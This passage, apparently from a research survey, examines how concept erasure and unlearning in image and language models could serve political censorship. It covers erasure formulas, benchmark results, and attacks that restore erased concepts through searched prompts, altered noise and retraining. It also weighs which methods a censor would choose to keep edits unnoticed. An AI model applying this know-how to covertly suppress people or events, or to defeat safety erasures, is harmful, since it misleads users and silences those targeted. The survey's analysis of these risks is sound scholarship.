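| Anchor | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.24, 0.76) |

Now a little of the target remains, and the protected concept has shifted even though it is on the list. The example exaggerates the problem because it has only two dimensions. A real model has 768, which leaves plenty of room unless the list is long. Most of the work since 2023 has tried to make editing work with long lists.

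### What appears instead

The formula works with any anchor. Gandikota and colleagues mapped the name of the artist Kelly McKernan to "art" and nudity to an empty prompt, which yields a generic picture. A language model can also supply the anchor. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, a team based mainly at Zhejiang University asked GPT-4 for the general category of each group of targets, and got "person" for celebrities and "bird" for macaws and bald eagles.

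An anchor can also be a specific alternative. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, so that "Superman" produced images of Batman. They present this as updating the model's knowledge. The calculation would be the same if the two names belonged to an opposition leader and his rival, although none of these papers tried this.

UCE can also change how often something appears without removing it. Stable Diffusion drew women in only 6% of its pictures of a "CEO". The researchers mapped "CEO" to a combination of the original concept and amounts of "male" and "female". They generated test pictures, had a program count the men and women, and adjusted the amounts, repeating this until the ratio was within five percentage points of the target. Across 35 professions, the average deviation from an even split fell from 67% to 22%.

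The user chooses the desired ratio. The researchers entered 50–50, but the procedure would also accept 90–10. A government that wanted more smiling faces in pictures of a particular region could use this version of the method, and the change would be harder to notice than an erasure because each picture would still look plausible. These papers include no test of whether such a target could be reached, but smiling is the kind of visible attribute the procedure needs, since a program has to be able to count it.

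### From one concept to a hundred

In one test of UCE, Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists from a model and protected the rest. With up to 100 artists erased, the images matched their prompts about as well as the original model's did. With 500 erased, image quality dropped sharply, and the researchers suspect that a model must retain some minimum number of artists to produce good images at all.

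Li and colleagues argue that UCE's formula is at fault because its compromise always leaves some error on the protected concepts in practice, and these errors accumulate as more targets are added. Their method, SPEED, allows only changes that have no effect on the protected vectors.

In the two-dimensional example, the direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the protected concept (0.6, 0.8), so a change that responds only to that direction leaves the protected concept unchanged, whatever it does to the target. The null space is the set of all such directions. Protecting one concept in two dimensions leaves a single free direction, and protecting a second, different concept leaves none, so no edit is possible. In a real model, the number of free directions is 768 minus the number of independent protected vectors.

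This is a problem because the protected lists are longer than that. Li and colleagues started with 1,352 fictional characters for one experiment and 1,734 artistic styles for another. They first calculate how far each protected concept would move if they erased the target without protection, and drop those that would move less than average, such as a lighthouse when the target is Snoopy. They then add slightly altered copies of the remaining concepts to cover similar inputs, and keep the output fixed for the start-of-prompt marker and the empty prompt, which both play a part in every picture. Finally, they treat directions that the protected concepts barely use as free to change. They edit only the value matrices, because the keys mostly govern layout.

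Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, found that halving the weights in the cross-attention layers made almost no difference to a picture of a cat, while rotating all of a layer's weights together by a small angle changed what the cat looked like. Rotating each part separately ruined the picture. They concluded that the direction of the weights carries the meaning and that the angles between them keep the model working. Their edit, OCE, therefore rotates a whole layer at once instead of adding something to it. A formula gives the best rotation.

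### Seconds, minutes and a disputed comparison

SPEED erased 10 celebrities in 3.8 seconds, 50 in 4.2 seconds and 100 in 5.0 seconds. Li and colleagues advertise a 350-fold speed-up over MACE, the method that turned Bill Clinton into an unknown man. MACE took 1,736 seconds to erase the same 100 people. UCE was faster than SPEED, at 2.1 seconds, but Li and colleagues claim that SPEED gives a better result.

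Both teams ran the 100-celebrity test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used the same face-recognition program to count how many pictures still showed the right person. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from the SPEED paper and the second from the OCE paper:

| Method | Time for 100 people | Erased people still recognised | Kept people still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | 90.2% / 99.2% | 89.7% / 97.5% |
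| UCE | 2.1 s / 2.1 s | 0.0% / 58.7% | 20.9% / 76.8% |
| MACE | 1,736 s / 1,800 s | 4.8% / 8.0% | 80.2% / 91.6% |
| SPEED | 5.0 s / 5.0 s | 5.9% / 5.2% | 85.5% / 92.7% |
| OCE | not tested / 4.3 s | not tested / 3.4% | not tested / 94.4% |

The two papers report conflicting results for UCE. In one, it erased everyone it was meant to erase but ruined most of the likenesses it was supposed to keep. In the other, more than half of the erased people were still recognisable. Even the unedited model scores differently in the two papers, so the teams must have measured somewhat differently, and their percentages shouldn't be compared. Each paper also ranks its own new method first, as usually happens when a method's inventors run the comparison. Still, both teams found that SPEED removes about 95% of recognisable likenesses and leaves most other celebrities intact, and Sun and colleagues had no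 reason to favour SPEED, which competes with their own method.

The times should also be compared with caution. Those for UCE and SPEED are identical in both papers to the tenth of a second, so Sun and colleagues probably copied them instead of measuring again. They point out that SPEED's five seconds exclude preparing the protected list. Their own 4.3 seconds, on a single professional graphics card, exclude a three-second calculation that they do once and reuse for every edit.

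The Zhejiang team erased a more varied set of 64 concepts at once: 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four words for nudity or sex. Earlier training methods add a separate set of weights for each concept, which the team considered wasteful for concepts of the same kind. It therefore trained one shared set for all the celebrities, another for the birds and so on. It also restricted the training to directions that have little to do with the general category, so that the model could still draw "a person" after the 30 celebrities were erased. This took 18 minutes on one graphics card, and grouping cut the added weights from 28.5 to 7.1 megabytes. After the edit, a program recognised the erased celebrities in 7.5% of the pictures meant to show them, and the kept ones in 83.4%.

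*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* also reports 218 minutes for UCE, which is hard to reconcile with the two seconds given elsewhere or the "less than 1 minute" its inventors reported. The number of concepts can't explain the gap. The 218 minutes may include preparatory steps that the other figures leave out.

Whichever reported running time is right, the computation is small enough for a government or a company. A provider that has to add names every week, as China's standard requires for keyword lists, could start from the original weights each time and rerun the calculation with the longer list. The length of the list is a more serious limit. The longest list in any of these experiments had 1,000 entries, a tenth of the Chinese standard's minimum for keywords, and by that point UCE's pictures bore little relation to their prompts. Many keywords would have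 no visual counterpart, or would be different spellings of the same name, so fewer edits would be needed. But replacing a whole keyword filter with concept editing would still go far beyond what researchers have tested.

Nearly all these figures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Some newer image models have no separate cross-attention layers, so the standard edit can't be used on them. Sun and colleagues instead edited layers that process the prompt's vectors in one such model, FLUX.1 dev, and removed Elon Musk, Mickey Mouse and Van Gogh's style from its pictures. Li and colleagues similarly adapted SPEED to Stable Diffusion 3. These results show that the approach can work on models with a different design, but the 100-person test hasn't been repeated on the newer ones. Sun and colleagues also warn that their calculation becomes more demanding as models grow.

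### Which politicians the tests erase

The 100-celebrity test is the closest thing the field has to a standard benchmark. Li and colleagues print the full list, which does not include Donald Trump. The erased half has the same five politicians as the MACE experiment, along with Melania Trump and the actor and former governor Arnold Schwarzenegger. The kept half includes George Bush, Jimmy Carter, Queen Elizabeth and Kim Jong Un.

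The split does not follow political lines, since both main American parties have presidents on each side. The list is alphabetical by first name, and the shorter tests take names from the top, so the 10-person test contains no politicians, while the 50-person test includes Obama and both Clintons. The Zhejiang team used the first 30 names, so it also erased Obama and Bill Clinton, and Kim, Carter and Bush were again among those kept. Several papers report erasing Obama because they reuse this list, not because their researchers each chose him separately as a good test.

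The list includes only people whom Stable Diffusion could draw well enough for the recognition program to identify. That favours Hollywood stars and leaves out nearly everyone an authoritarian government would want to remove. The list has no Chinese politicians or dissidents. The model may have no likeness of a little-known dissident to erase. It may have a poor likeness of one with an international following, but these experiments can't show how well an edit would work on that.

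The scores are also averages over the whole group. If 5.9% of pictures still show the right person, the failures could be spread evenly across the names or all come from a few, possibly including Obama's.

In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) erased 18 concepts one at a time with 11 methods, including UCE and MACE. Four of the concepts were people: the politicians Donald Trump, Shinzo Abe and Angela Merkel, and the actress Emma Watson. For each person, they gave the original and edited models the same prompt and had an AI system describe both pictures. The score is the similarity between the two descriptions, from 0 to 1, but it drops to zero if the erased person is still recognisable. A high score therefore means that the person is gone and the rest of the picture is much as the user requested, which is close to what a censor would want from silent substitution.

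All 11 methods scored between 0.93 and 0.98 for all three politicians. Only one badly damaged the model's other abilities. Trump was no harder to remove than Emma Watson when the prompt named him, but three methods failed almost completely when it only hinted at him.

Several methods scored zero on "cat", meaning that the cat still appeared every time, and most did badly on "dog". Fuchi and Takagi observe that proper nouns are generally easy to erase and that common nouns can be difficult. They don't establish why, but one plausible reason is that a famous name has one meaning and few synonyms, while a cat appears in many pictures under many descriptions. If that is right, a named leader is among the easiest political targets, and "protest" or "police" would be much harder to erase.

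### Events and symbols

None of these studies erased a political event, flag, party emblem or slogan. Gandikota and colleagues mention "removing harmful symbols" as a possible use, but the objects they erased were ten everyday categories in a standard image collection, such as French horns, golf balls and petrol pumps. On average, a program recognised the erased object in 78.2% of pictures before the edit and 2.6% after. "Church" was one of the harder categories to erase, falling from 73.8% to 8.4%.

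The closest stand-in for a political symbol is the Starbucks logo, one of Fuchi and Takagi's copyrighted targets. Like a party emblem, it is a fixed graphic design with its own name. When prompts asked for the logo, all 11 methods removed it, with scores of 0.94 or higher. Results for a well-known flag would probably be similar, except that flags also appear in the background of many pictures whose prompts never mention them.

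An event is harder to remove than a logo. An edit could make the model respond to the name "Tiananmen Square protests" with a picture of tourists in the square. But the protests also consist of ordinary things in a particular arrangement: a crowd, a square, soldiers, a man in front of a column of tanks. Erasing tanks and crowds would spoil many harmless pictures, so an editor would need to remove only the combination. Sun and colleagues list concepts that depend on relations between things as a problem for further work.

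The results for nudity suggest how an edit to remove an event might fall short. A model can produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't name it, and UCE's edit to the cross-attention layers reduced nudity by only 49% on a set of risky prompts, although the same formula removed French horns completely. Similarly, an edit aimed at the words "Tiananmen Square protests" acts only when the prompt contains something close to those words, so a user who describes the man and the tanks may still get an image of the scene.

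## What survives an erasure and what else it damages

Most edited image models no longer draw an erased concept when a prompt names it, but many can still be made to. Erasing one concept also tends to weaken related ones. A censor would care about both problems, because a political edit has to last and users must not notice it.

Evidence of incomplete removal appeared soon after the first editing methods. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) tested seven methods, which all worked when the prompt named the concept but failed against inputs designed to get around the edit. On average, a program recognised the erased objects in 10% of pictures made without these inputs and 58% of pictures made with them.

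### Avoiding a concept or losing it

If an edited model draws a stranger when asked for Bill Clinton, it may have lost Clinton's likeness, or it may still have it but be steered away from it. The picture can look the same either way. Even a prompt of random letters usually produces a coherent image, so a normal-looking picture doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure can work, removal and avoidance. Removal makes the model unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input, while avoidance redirects the prompt and may leave the model able to draw it. The paper also warns that erasure could be misused to suppress "culturally or politically significant concepts", a risk few papers in this field mention.

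The team erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and looked for traces in four ways:

- They searched for inputs, not necessarily real words, that would bring the concept back.
- They gave the edited model visual context, either a picture with a part masked out or one that the unedited model had started.
- They added extra noise while the model was drawing, so that it explored more possible pictures, and kept the best match from several runs.
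- They tracked what the model drew in the concept's place as the edit grew stronger.

The table shows how often a program recognised the erased concept under some of these tests. The last column shows how often it recognised concepts the edit was supposed to leave alone.

| Method | Concept named | Input found by search | Picture started by the unedited model | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
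| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

UCE edits the model with a single formula, and ESD, a 2023 method, trains the model away from a concept. RECE repeats a calculation like UCE's to catch inputs that would bring the concept back. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then shifts the original's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that get around the edit and trains against them. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to be worse at producing the concept.

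UCE appears to erase a concept almost perfectly when the prompt names it. But an input found by search brought the concept back in 71% of pictures, close to the unedited model's 78%. This is unsurprising because UCE only redirects the prompt. Gradient ascent left much less of the concept in the model, but also made the model much worse at drawing other things.

No single probe was enough to show that a concept had been erased. The task-vector model resisted the search well, but it could still recognisably fill in the masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. In some cases, adding noise recovered a church that the searches had not.

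The methods also differed in what they produced in place of the erased concept. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce the same replacement repeatedly, while ESD produced more varied pictures. A censor might prefer the variety, because users would more easily notice a recurring substitute.

### Attacks and repairs

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, found another way to bring back erased concepts. Their attack keeps the prompt the same and changes only the random noise from which the picture starts. They tested it on nudity, Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object, and it succeeded in 57% to 97% of cases against eight existing erasure methods. An attempt counted as a success if any of 30 candidate pictures contained the concept, so the success rate for a single picture would be lower.

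The same paper introduces a more resistant erasure method, CeFlune. It compares the model's internal activity with and without the concept in the prompt, finds the components that respond to the concept, and retrains only those. To erase parachutes, it changed about 2% of the model's components in 36 minutes. The noise attack still succeeded against CeFlune 44% of the time. Averaged over five attacks, the success rate was 24% for CeFlune, 28% for STEREO and 61% for UCE.

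Someone who holds the weights can also retrain the model. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, erased ten objects. Before erasure, a program recognised the objects in 75% of pictures. ESD cut this to 0.5%, and a brief round of retraining raised it to 77%. UCE cut it to 11%, and retraining raised it to 49% or 58%, depending on the technique. For the one object they timed, retraining took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

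Retraining can give a model knowledge it never had, so these recoveries don't prove that the original knowledge survived. The result is the same for the censor either way, because the model can produce the banned pictures again.

Resistance to attacks also doesn't guarantee resistance to retraining. After Li, Liu and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with CeFlune, it was missing from 99% of the pictures that should have shown it. After a short round of retraining, it appeared in all of them. When they used AdvUnlearn instead, retraining reduced the share of pictures missing the style only from 92% to 72.5%. But AdvUnlearn took 53 hours to erase parachutes, while UCE took 1.4 seconds.

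A censor with a long list would therefore have to choose between speed and durability. The methods that erase a hundred names in seconds are close relatives of UCE, and the more durable methods take much longer for each concept. CeFlune also became less reliable when it erased several concepts at once. In a test with five concepts, it removed the targeted concept from an average of 96% of pictures when it erased them separately and 84% when it erased them together.

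The choice of method also depends on the model. On Stable Diffusion 3, the six concepts were already missing from 31% of the unedited model's pictures. An adapted version of UCE raised this only to 35%, while CeFlune raised it to 97%. A provider using a newer model couldn't assume that UCE's fast edit would work, let alone last.

### Damage to related concepts

Damage to the rest of the model could reveal a political edit. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured this damage on 25 objects in five groups, generating 500 pictures of each. Erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, made the model much worse at generating related breeds but had little effect on most vehicles, instruments and buildings.

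Oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) were exceptions. The unedited model drew them recognisably only about 60% of the time, and every erasure made it worse at both. Even erasing Taylor Swift, which did little harm to the other objects, affected these two.

Li, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with artists when they erased Van Gogh. The styles of five other painters were missing from 6% of the pictures meant to show them before any edit, from 13% after erasure with UCE, and from 37% after erasure with ESD. Five everyday objects were almost unaffected by these two methods. Another method, SAeUron, removed Van Gogh from every picture but also removed all five objects from every picture, so a perfect erasure score can mean that the model is broken.

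In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) report wider damage than the other studies. They tested six methods on 5,056 prompts that combined objects with sizes, colours and materials, such as "small red wooden car". Before the edits, a program recognised the things that should have survived in about 92% of pictures; afterwards, it recognised them in 53% to 67%. The prompts may explain some of the difference from the other studies, because they described surviving and erased objects with the same colours and materials.

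Some of the damage was easy to see. After the researchers erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. A user would probably notice that something was wrong with the model, but might not guess that someone had edited it.

### Describing the target without naming it

A user may be able to get around an edit with an ordinary prompt, without an attack. Saha and colleagues found that after they erased a broad category such as "vehicle", prompts for its members, such as "car", still produced the erased concept in more than 80% of cases across six categories. If a censor erased only the word "protest", prompts naming particular protests might still work.

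Prompts that only suggest an erased concept can also bring it back. Fuchi and Takagi erased Van Gogh's style, then used prompts that suggested it without naming it, for example by mentioning a swirling starry night. Nine of their 11 methods scored 0.02 or less out of 1, meaning the style almost always came back. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model edited to remove blood, which may still draw bloodstains if the prompt contains words such as "red", "wound" and "stain".

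A longer list of banned phrases would catch some of these prompts, but it would affect a greater number of harmless requests as its wording became more ordinary.

### A face, a flag and an event

No study covered here tested whether the erasure of a flag or a political event lasts or what else it damages, and the main durability tests did not include faces. The comparison below is therefore inferred from experiments on other concepts.

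A leader's face is probably easier to erase than an object or an artistic style. Zhang and colleagues traced how erasure worked for 100 celebrities, 100 objects and 100 artistic styles. For celebrities, the effect was concentrated in fewer cross-attention layers than for objects or styles, and less of the target remained after the edit. This supports the earlier finding that proper names are easier to erase than common nouns.

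The result of an erasure depends on the anchor, the concept substituted for the erased one. When Zhang and colleagues used the fast method SPEED to map a group of celebrities to "a person", a recognition program still identified 24% of them, compared with about 6% in a test by SPEED's inventors. Choosing a separate substitute for each celebrity cut the figure to 13%, and the program still recognised about 89% of the celebrities who were meant to remain.

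An indirect description can also get the model to draw an erased leader, as happened with Donald Trump under three of the methods that Fuchi and Takagi tested. Erasing a leader would probably do most damage to the model's images of people it associates with that leader, such as relatives, rivals and predecessors. If the result for oboes and bell cotes applies to people, the model could also get worse at drawing obscure figures whom nobody had listed, and a little-known dissident might disappear.

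A flag should also be easy to remove when the prompt names it, as the Starbucks logo was. When prompts only hinted at the logo, Fuchi and Takagi's methods scored between 0.51 and 0.77. None of the methods failed completely, but the score also falls when the rest of the picture changes, so it doesn't measure how often the logo returned. Most flags are simpler than that logo, and a user could describe one by its colours and stripes without naming it.

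Erasing a banned flag could also damage other flags with a similar design. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that edits guided by reference pictures can suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. If the edit also spoiled the flags of two neighbouring countries, users would have an obvious clue that the model had been altered.

An event made of ordinary parts, such as soldiers, a crowd and a square, is the hardest target to erase because only the combination is banned. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It studied pictures that are harmful only because of how they combine harmless concepts, and tested nine erasure methods in the image model SDXL on the ten most frequent pairs of such concepts. The methods reduced the harmful combinations only slightly and made the model much worse at drawing both the targets and unrelated things. The methods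 were developed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which may be part of the problem.

An edit could still block the event's name and a few well-known phrases for it, but a service filter that inspects the finished picture seems better for stopping users who describe the scene instead.

### Hosted services and downloaded weights

How durable an edit needs to be depends on who uses the model. An ordinary user of a hosted service can type prompts but can't inspect or retrain the model. Of the five attacks that Li, Liu and colleagues compared, only one works without access to the model's internals. It succeeded in 11% of cases on average, compared with about 70% for the two strongest attacks, and the pictures it produced generally matched the prompts poorly.

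A shallow edit may therefore be enough for a hosted service, especially when the target is a named person. Indirect descriptions could still get around the edit, but the provider could monitor prompts, add a filter, and update the edit whenever users found a new phrase that worked. Most users would also have no reason to look for such phrases if the substitute picture seemed normal.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can use any of these attacks or retrain the model, and the provider can't see it. One person could repair the model and share the repaired copy with people who lack the skill. But somebody first has to suspect that something is missing, and the repair needs either pictures of the banned subject or another model that can still draw it. Both are easy to find for a famous leader but may not be for a little-known dissident in a country that has already removed their photographs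 from the web.

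## Removing facts and topics from language models

Erasing a name from an image model mostly means breaking the link between a phrase and a likeness. A language model, however, can make hundreds of statements about the same person or event, and users can ask about each one in many ways. Researchers can overwrite single facts, train a model to unlearn a topic, or delete the internal features that represent a concept. None of these methods reliably removes everything the model could use to infer the erased information.

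### Why text is harder than pictures

A model that seems to have forgotten a fact may still recall it when the question is worded differently. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, argue that a model has forgotten a fact only if it fails every version of the question. They had other language models write 15 paraphrases of each question, and also put unrelated questions and answers in front of the question. Counting a fact as remembered if any version drew the right answer raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models by up to 43%.

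According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others, so an edit made with English questions may leave the model's answers in Chinese unchanged.

Inference is harder to deal with. A model can often deduce an erased fact from the facts it retains, which it cannot do with an erased face and other faces. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano. The model can easily infer this if it still has the facts that Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

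### Overwriting one association

The best-known early method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle".

The team first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a small language model, recalls such facts. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model tended to answer incorrectly, then restored its internal activity one piece at a time to see which piece brought back the correct answer. Across 1,000 statements, the strongest early effect came from the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each token separately, were responsible.

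To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME then takes three steps:

1. It records the activity that "Space Needle" produces at the chosen layer, averaged over several contexts. This is the key, k.
2. It searches for an output, v, that would make the model answer "Paris" while still treating the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.
3. It changes the layer's weight matrix W so that k now produces v.

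The last step is a single formula:

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C summarises the keys the layer usually receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by k cancels the fraction and leaves exactly v. For another subject with key q, the output shifts by (v − Wk) times kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k, a ratio that is close to zero if the two keys have little in common. UCE later adapted this kind of calculation to image models.

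After ROME inserted a false fact, GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was a paraphrase. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it assigned the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. The edited model also generated made-up supporting details. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text saying he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

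ROME edits one fact at a time and in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads the changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. When MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the edits succeeded on 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. Accuracy on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. The run took about seven and a half hours.

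Even 10,000 edited facts may not be enough for a censor, since hundreds can involve a single dissident. Adding edits later is also risky. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that successive MEMIT edits increasingly disturbed other facts and undid some earlier edits, so a provider would do better to apply the whole updated list to the original weights, as with image models.

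Both methods replace an answer without updating the facts that follow from it. In an example from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), changing the US president from Biden to Trump should also change the first lady, but not the capital or the currency. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that editing methods often fail to make such related changes. When *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 single edits to well-known subjects, MEMIT got only 19% of the logically implied facts right, and the newer AlphaEdit got 21%. The old answer may also remain in the model. In some experiments in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), researchers who were allowed a few guesses recovered "deleted" facts up to 89% of the time.

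### Unlearning by further training

Unlearning usually starts with a forget set of text containing what the model should lose and a retain set containing what it should keep. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, one for remembering the forget set and one for changes in the model's behaviour on the retain set.

Methods differ mainly in the first penalty. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the original answers, and because nothing limits how far, it can wreck the model. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set. JensUn, by Singh and colleagues, trains the model to answer "No idea".

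JensUn relies on a measure of error that pushes the model only weakly at first. Suppose the model initially gives the first token of "No idea" a probability of 1%. The usual measure, KL divergence, pushes on the model's output with a strength of 2 × 0.99 = 1.98. JensUn's measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, pushes with a strength of 0.01 × 0.99 × ln(101), or about 0.05. The retain penalty has no effect at first, so a strong initial push does damage that later training doesn't repair.

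After unlearning with JensUn, a three-billion-parameter Llama model answered no question about the forgotten facts correctly, however it was worded, and its other answers stayed about as good as before. Little of the knowledge returned after further training on other material. The forgotten topics included historical events such as the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. The model also wrongly refused some related questions. This is the most encouraging result for a would-be censor, but Singh and colleagues chose less prominent facts, and an event that millions of web pages discuss would probably be harder to remove.

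Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set a stricter test called deep unlearning, in which the model must also lose enough related facts that nobody can deduce the target from the rest. In their invented family, Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If a model forgets this but remembers that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, someone can still deduce it. Four common methods either left enough related facts to deduce a single target fact or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions needing several steps of reasoning often recovered unlearned facts more easily than direct questions did.

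In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues tried to remove the supporting facts as well. They chose 100 facts about Harry Potter's world and searched two recent open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, for chains of facts that implied them. Then they compared removing the targets alone, removing every supporting fact, and removing only a "minimum cut", the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain. These are the results with gradient ascent, with Qwen first and Gemma second:

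| Facts removed | Weakening of the supporting chains (0 to 1) | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 100% / 100% | 90.0% / 81.4% |
| Targets only | 0.80 / 0.55 | 88.5% / 88.8% | 89.4% / 74.0% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 / 1.00 | 70.7% / 0% | 87.4% / 0% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 / 0.69 | 74.5% / 90.5% | 88.6% / 69.8% |

Removing everything made Gemma unusable. The minimum cut avoided this but left many of Gemma's chains usable. It also worked less well on longer lists of targets. In Qwen, the average score for weakening the chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

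A model may also identify an answer it can no longer produce. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) applied RMU to geography facts in two Qwen models. The deepest edits made the models much worse at ranking the right completion first, but the models still picked out every true answer when asked yes-or-no questions about each candidate. All of these edits also exceeded the researchers' limit for damage elsewhere.

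Developers often train models with high-precision numbers and release the weights with fewer digits. Rounding can erase any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight, so an edit that makes only small changes may pass a test during training but be partly lost in the published model.

### Deleting the features of a concept

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that aims to remove a whole topic instead of a list of facts. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable idea.

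To erase Greek culture, for instance, the researchers picked a few characteristic words, such as "Greek" and "Athens", and a program added close variants. The program then looked for features that made the model more likely to produce those words. A person discarded features that also covered other subjects, such as nationalities in general, usually in less than a minute. The autoencoder broke down the vectors stored in the MLP weights, and the researchers selected the vectors in which a chosen feature was strong. They set that feature to a negative value, rebuilt each vector and wrote it back into the model.

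They tested PISCES on 11 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The concepts were Harry Potter, golf, baseball, ancient Rome, Greek culture, the Republic of Ireland, guns, gambling, cannabis, pornography and uranium. The comparison included MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RMU and ELM, which trains a small set of additional weights. Each figure is a percentage of the unedited model's score, with Gemma first:

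| Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

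PISCES removed only slightly more knowledge of a concept than the best rival method. Its advantage was clearer after retraining on text about the concept that left out the answers to the test questions. Llama then recovered nearly everything that the other methods had removed, but only about two-thirds of its original score after PISCES.

The Republic of Ireland is the closest of the 11 to a political target. After the edit, Gemma kept 10.7% of its original accuracy on it. When the researchers asked the edited model which Irish rock band is the country's best-selling musical act, it named the Beatles as the best-selling band in "the country of the UK", an example of silent substitution in text.

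Results depended on whether the autoencoder had a feature for the concept. For uranium, it had only features for nuclear matters in general, and Gemma kept 36.8% of its accuracy. A well-known massacre might have its own feature, or it might share one with protests or with China, and deleting a shared feature would damage the model's knowledge of both topics.

Tests by Proud and Fram also raise some doubt about whether the precise targeting matters. They tested PISCES and three other methods that try to locate knowledge before removing it. Each method either failed to beat untargeted edits or gave inconclusive results when compared with edits at random places.

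### Using fact editors to forget

In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) tested whether methods built to change facts could also remove them. They used a version of Llama 2 trained on questions and answers about invented authors, and tried to make it forget a tenth of that material. Because the authors are fictional, the researchers could compare the result with a model that had never been trained on the material to be forgotten.

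The three editors tested were ROME, which changes the model's weights; WISE, which stores its edits in a side memory; and IKE, which leaves the model unchanged and puts examples of the new answers into the prompt. Each was tested with three replacements: the word "dummy", a plausible wrong answer, and an evasive reply that changed the subject.

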